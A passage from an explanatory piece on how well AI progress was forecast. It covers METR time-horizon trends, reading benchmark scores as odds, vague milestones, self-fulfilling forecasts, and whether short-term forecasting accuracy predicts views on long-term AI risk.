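LEAP's panelists seem to have given the newer trend even less weight. Their forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December, up from 1.5 in April, implies a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's original trend. At the 4.3-month doubling time METR had published in January, the horizon would reach 5.8 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6.

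People also misread benchmark scores because a model that improves steadily gains few points at first, many in the middle and few near the end. It can help to look at the odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. If the odds double at each step, a score of 2% rises to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. The first step adds two points and the last adds 17, though the underlying improvement is the same. Todd, who admits missing this, treated a rise from 10% to 12% as comparable to one from 2% to 4%.

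The best score on FrontierMath, for example, rose from 2% in late 2024 to 41% at the end of 2025, which is about five doublings of the odds of a correct answer. Over the next nine months it rose to 94%, another four and a half doublings. Measured this way, progress was only about a fifth faster in the second period, although the rise in the score looked like a sudden leap.

Forecasters also assumed that what is hardest for people would be hardest for AI. Todd expected a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas. Mayland considered that this assumption might be wrong and tried to correct for it, but still thought that Millennium problems needed deep thought over very long periods. In Binder's data, AI solved the most-studied problems at least as quickly as less prominent ones, so a problem's fame and past failures to solve it were poor measures of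 its difficulty for AI.

Two people can grade the same year differently when a milestone is vague. *AI 2027* said that AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees", and its authors graded that passage as fairly accurate. The ledger lists Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a failure. Both grades are defensible, because neither prediction specified how much work an agent must do to count. The Clay institute's rules, by contrast, are exact but measure something other than when AI solved the problem.

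Company leaders have incentives to name early dates, and forecasters can also misjudge other people's incentives. Many of those who underestimated AI scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because they might attract scrutiny, but the companies published them.

Finally, a forecast can change what people do. Hinton's came with advice to stop training radiologists. If medical schools had followed it, the number of radiologists might have fallen even though AI couldn't replace them, and the ledger's test, which is based partly on headcount, might have counted the forecast as correct. A warning can instead make itself false. If *AI 2027* had persuaded governments to slow AI development, as its authors wanted, its dates would have been wrong.

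### Does accuracy over two years predict accuracy over twenty?

The tournament was partly designed to test whether more accurate forecasters hold different views about long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of these risks, including the risk of human extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy on these questions did not identify a group whose long-term estimates deserved more trust.

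This doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-range forecasting, because nobody knows yet which long-range forecasts are right. But there is good reason to expect the connection to be weak. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Ege Erdil, who had very different dates for AGI, disagreed less about how fast benchmark scores would rise than about what the scores meant. Two years of scores can't settle what they mean, because that depends on how much of a job the benchmarks leave out and how long that part takes to automate.

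Recent results can still weaken particular reasons for expecting a late date. Someone who thought AGI was decades away because AI couldn't produce original mathematics should now expect it sooner, but someone whose reason was slow progress in robotics has learned much less from the Riemann hypothesis. The results affect forecasts of brain emulation and molecular manufacturing even less, except insofar as AI might speed up the research.

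The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave a median of 9%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he has, and 0.0001 and 0.008 if he hasn't. In the second case both groups will look very accurate, even if AGI arrives the following year.
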